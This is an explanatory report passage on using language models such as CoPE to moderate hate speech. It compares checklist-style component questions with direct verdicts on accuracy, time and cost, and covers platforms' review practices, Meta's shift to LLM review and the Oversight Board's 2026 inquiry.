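The model was trained on policies that contradict one another, so that it could label the training posts correctly only by following the text of each policy, rather than a general idea of what is offensive. The same post might count as hate speech under a policy that bans microaggressions but be allowed under one that bans only violent threats against a few groups. Some versions of a policy differed by a single protected characteristic.

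This works only if the policies are clear. Chakrabarti and colleagues had one language model reword each draft policy and another system label posts under both wordings. They reviewed the posts that got different labels, revised the draft, and repeated the process until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9. A team writing a checklist could test its questions the same way, since a question whose answer changes when someone rewords it is probably ambiguous.

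CoPE's policies list what is banned and what is exempt, much like a checklist, but its output doesn't include reasons or show which item the model applied. Chakrabarti and colleagues leave explanations to future work. They also tested the model only in English and excluded policies that require guessing an author's intentions. That exclusion matters for hate speech because a platform may want to exempt people who quote abuse to condemn it.

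In its developers' own tests, CoPE did at least as well on hate speech as GPT-4o, a much larger model. But when Paschalides and colleagues gave CoPE each dataset's definition, its agreement with the labels fell on three of the four datasets. Annotators don't always follow the definition, though, so CoPE may have applied it more faithfully than they did.

Karg uses CoPE to apply each archived version of the platforms' rules to test statements, and reports that CoPE makes mistakes when a rule is short and broad. Snapchat's rule, for example, bans demeaning or defaming people, or promoting discrimination against them, because of characteristics such as their religion or immigration status. CoPE labelled criticism of immigration policy as a violation of several versions of this rule. A platform can also have several penalties, such as removing a post or showing it to fewer people. Karg asks CoPE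 about each penalty separately, because asking about two at once changed its answers.

CoPE can also be used with a checklist. When Paschalides and colleagues had it answer component questions one at a time, its accuracy barely changed. A platform could give CoPE the whole policy for routine decisions and ask the separate questions only when a user appeals. But these answers would be new judgements and might not explain the original verdict.

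### Time and money

The smallest model took an average of 0.17 seconds per text to answer all ten xList-Hate questions on a single graphics processor, and the largest took 2.7 seconds. These averages come from a run of 39,568 texts, so they measure throughput rather than how long one user would wait.

Tonneau and colleagues' estimates imply about 78 million original tweets a day in eight languages. Checking all of them at the xList-Hate speeds would take about 150 such processors with the smallest model and 2,400 with the largest. Girón and colleagues point out that the checklist took roughly as long to run as fine-tuning on the same dataset. That comparison makes the checklist look more efficient than it would be in use, because a model needs fine-tuning only when the data or policy changes, while the checklist requires ten new answers for every post.

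HateDecide measured the extra time and price of splitting the question on the short texts in HateCheck, where the rule needs two answers:

| Model | Time for a direct verdict | Time with component questions | Price of 1,000 direct verdicts | Price increase with component questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | 0.05 seconds | At most 9% more | Not priced | Not priced |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.18 seconds | 0.34 seconds | Not priced | Not priced |
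| Jev | 0.34 seconds | At most 9% more | $0.033 | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.84 seconds | At most 9% more | $0.120 | About 7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.43 seconds | Slightly less | $1.177 | About 7% |

The first two models have no listed price because they ran on the researchers' own hardware. CoPE's time also roughly doubled. On the Dynamically Generated dataset, where the rule needs three answers, the checklist raised Jev's price by 139%.

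A checklist can cost more without taking longer, because some systems process several questions at once. The checklist raised the price only slightly for Luna and Sol, probably because each model returned all its answers in one response and processed the same long policy text with or without the checklist. Making ten separate calls, as in xList-Hate, would cost much more.

The choice of model affects cost far more than the choice of method. At these prices, 78 million texts a day would cost about $2,600 with Jev's direct verdicts and $4,200 with its component questions. With Sol, they would cost about $92,000 and $98,000.

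Mullick and colleagues' system avoids most of the extra work by stopping early. The first question is whether a post is hateful, and the six questions about characteristics follow only if the answer is yes. If 2% of posts get a yes to the first question, the average is 1.12 questions per post instead of seven.

### How platforms review hate speech now

Large platforms have combined automatic systems with human reviewers for years. In a statement published by the European Commission (2022), YouTube said it used "a combination of humans and machines" to detect hate speech. In the usual arrangement, as Calabrese and colleagues described it in 2024, an automatic system removes posts that it classifies as breaking the rules with high confidence, and trained reviewers handle less certain cases, users' reports and appeals.

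Meta is now giving much of the reviewers' work to language models, under a plan it announced in March 2026. In June, MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) relayed a report that Meta was speeding up the change and would send more human review requests to language models by the end of the year.

Accounts of how well this works conflict. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told The Guardian the change had been a "mess". They said that the systems handled nuance poorly, especially in languages other than English, and wrongly removed posts, and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, since a system can make fewer mistakes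 on average and still handle unusual cases badly. Meta's figures don't separate hate speech from other violations.

There is little public evidence that platforms use sequences of yes/no questions to review hate speech. Chakrabarti and colleagues write that platforms largely forbid frontline reviewers to use discretion, and give them detailed rules to limit personal judgement. Such rules could easily be written as a checklist, but a reviewer could also read them and give one overall verdict. Mullick and colleagues suggest that a platform can turn its policy into yes/no questions for reviewers because these are more intuitive to apply. But they tested hate speech and spam policies they had compiled from several platforms' rules, so their paper is not evidence of how LinkedIn's reviewers work. Meta's statement to The Guardian doesn't specify whether its language models answer separate questions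 or give a verdict in one step.

### The Oversight Board's inquiry

The Oversight Board may provide more information about Meta's system. It announced on 1 October 2026 that it was studying the use of language models in moderation. According to its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system and will write guidance for all companies that use such models.

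The Board had welcomed Meta's plan in March, partly because language models could give users better explanations and spare reviewers from reading disturbing posts. It also warned that the models have trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and called for independent oversight and for data on how well the system performs.

For the new study, the Board asked the public how platforms should pass cases to human reviewers, explain decisions, handle appeals, and test and audit their systems. The individual answers on a checklist could help with all of these, although the Board's announcement doesn't mention checklists. CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that monitors antisemitism online, submitted a comment on the need to interpret posts in context and on uneven enforcement against widely followed accounts that repeatedly spread hate. The Board had not published its findings by early December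 2026.
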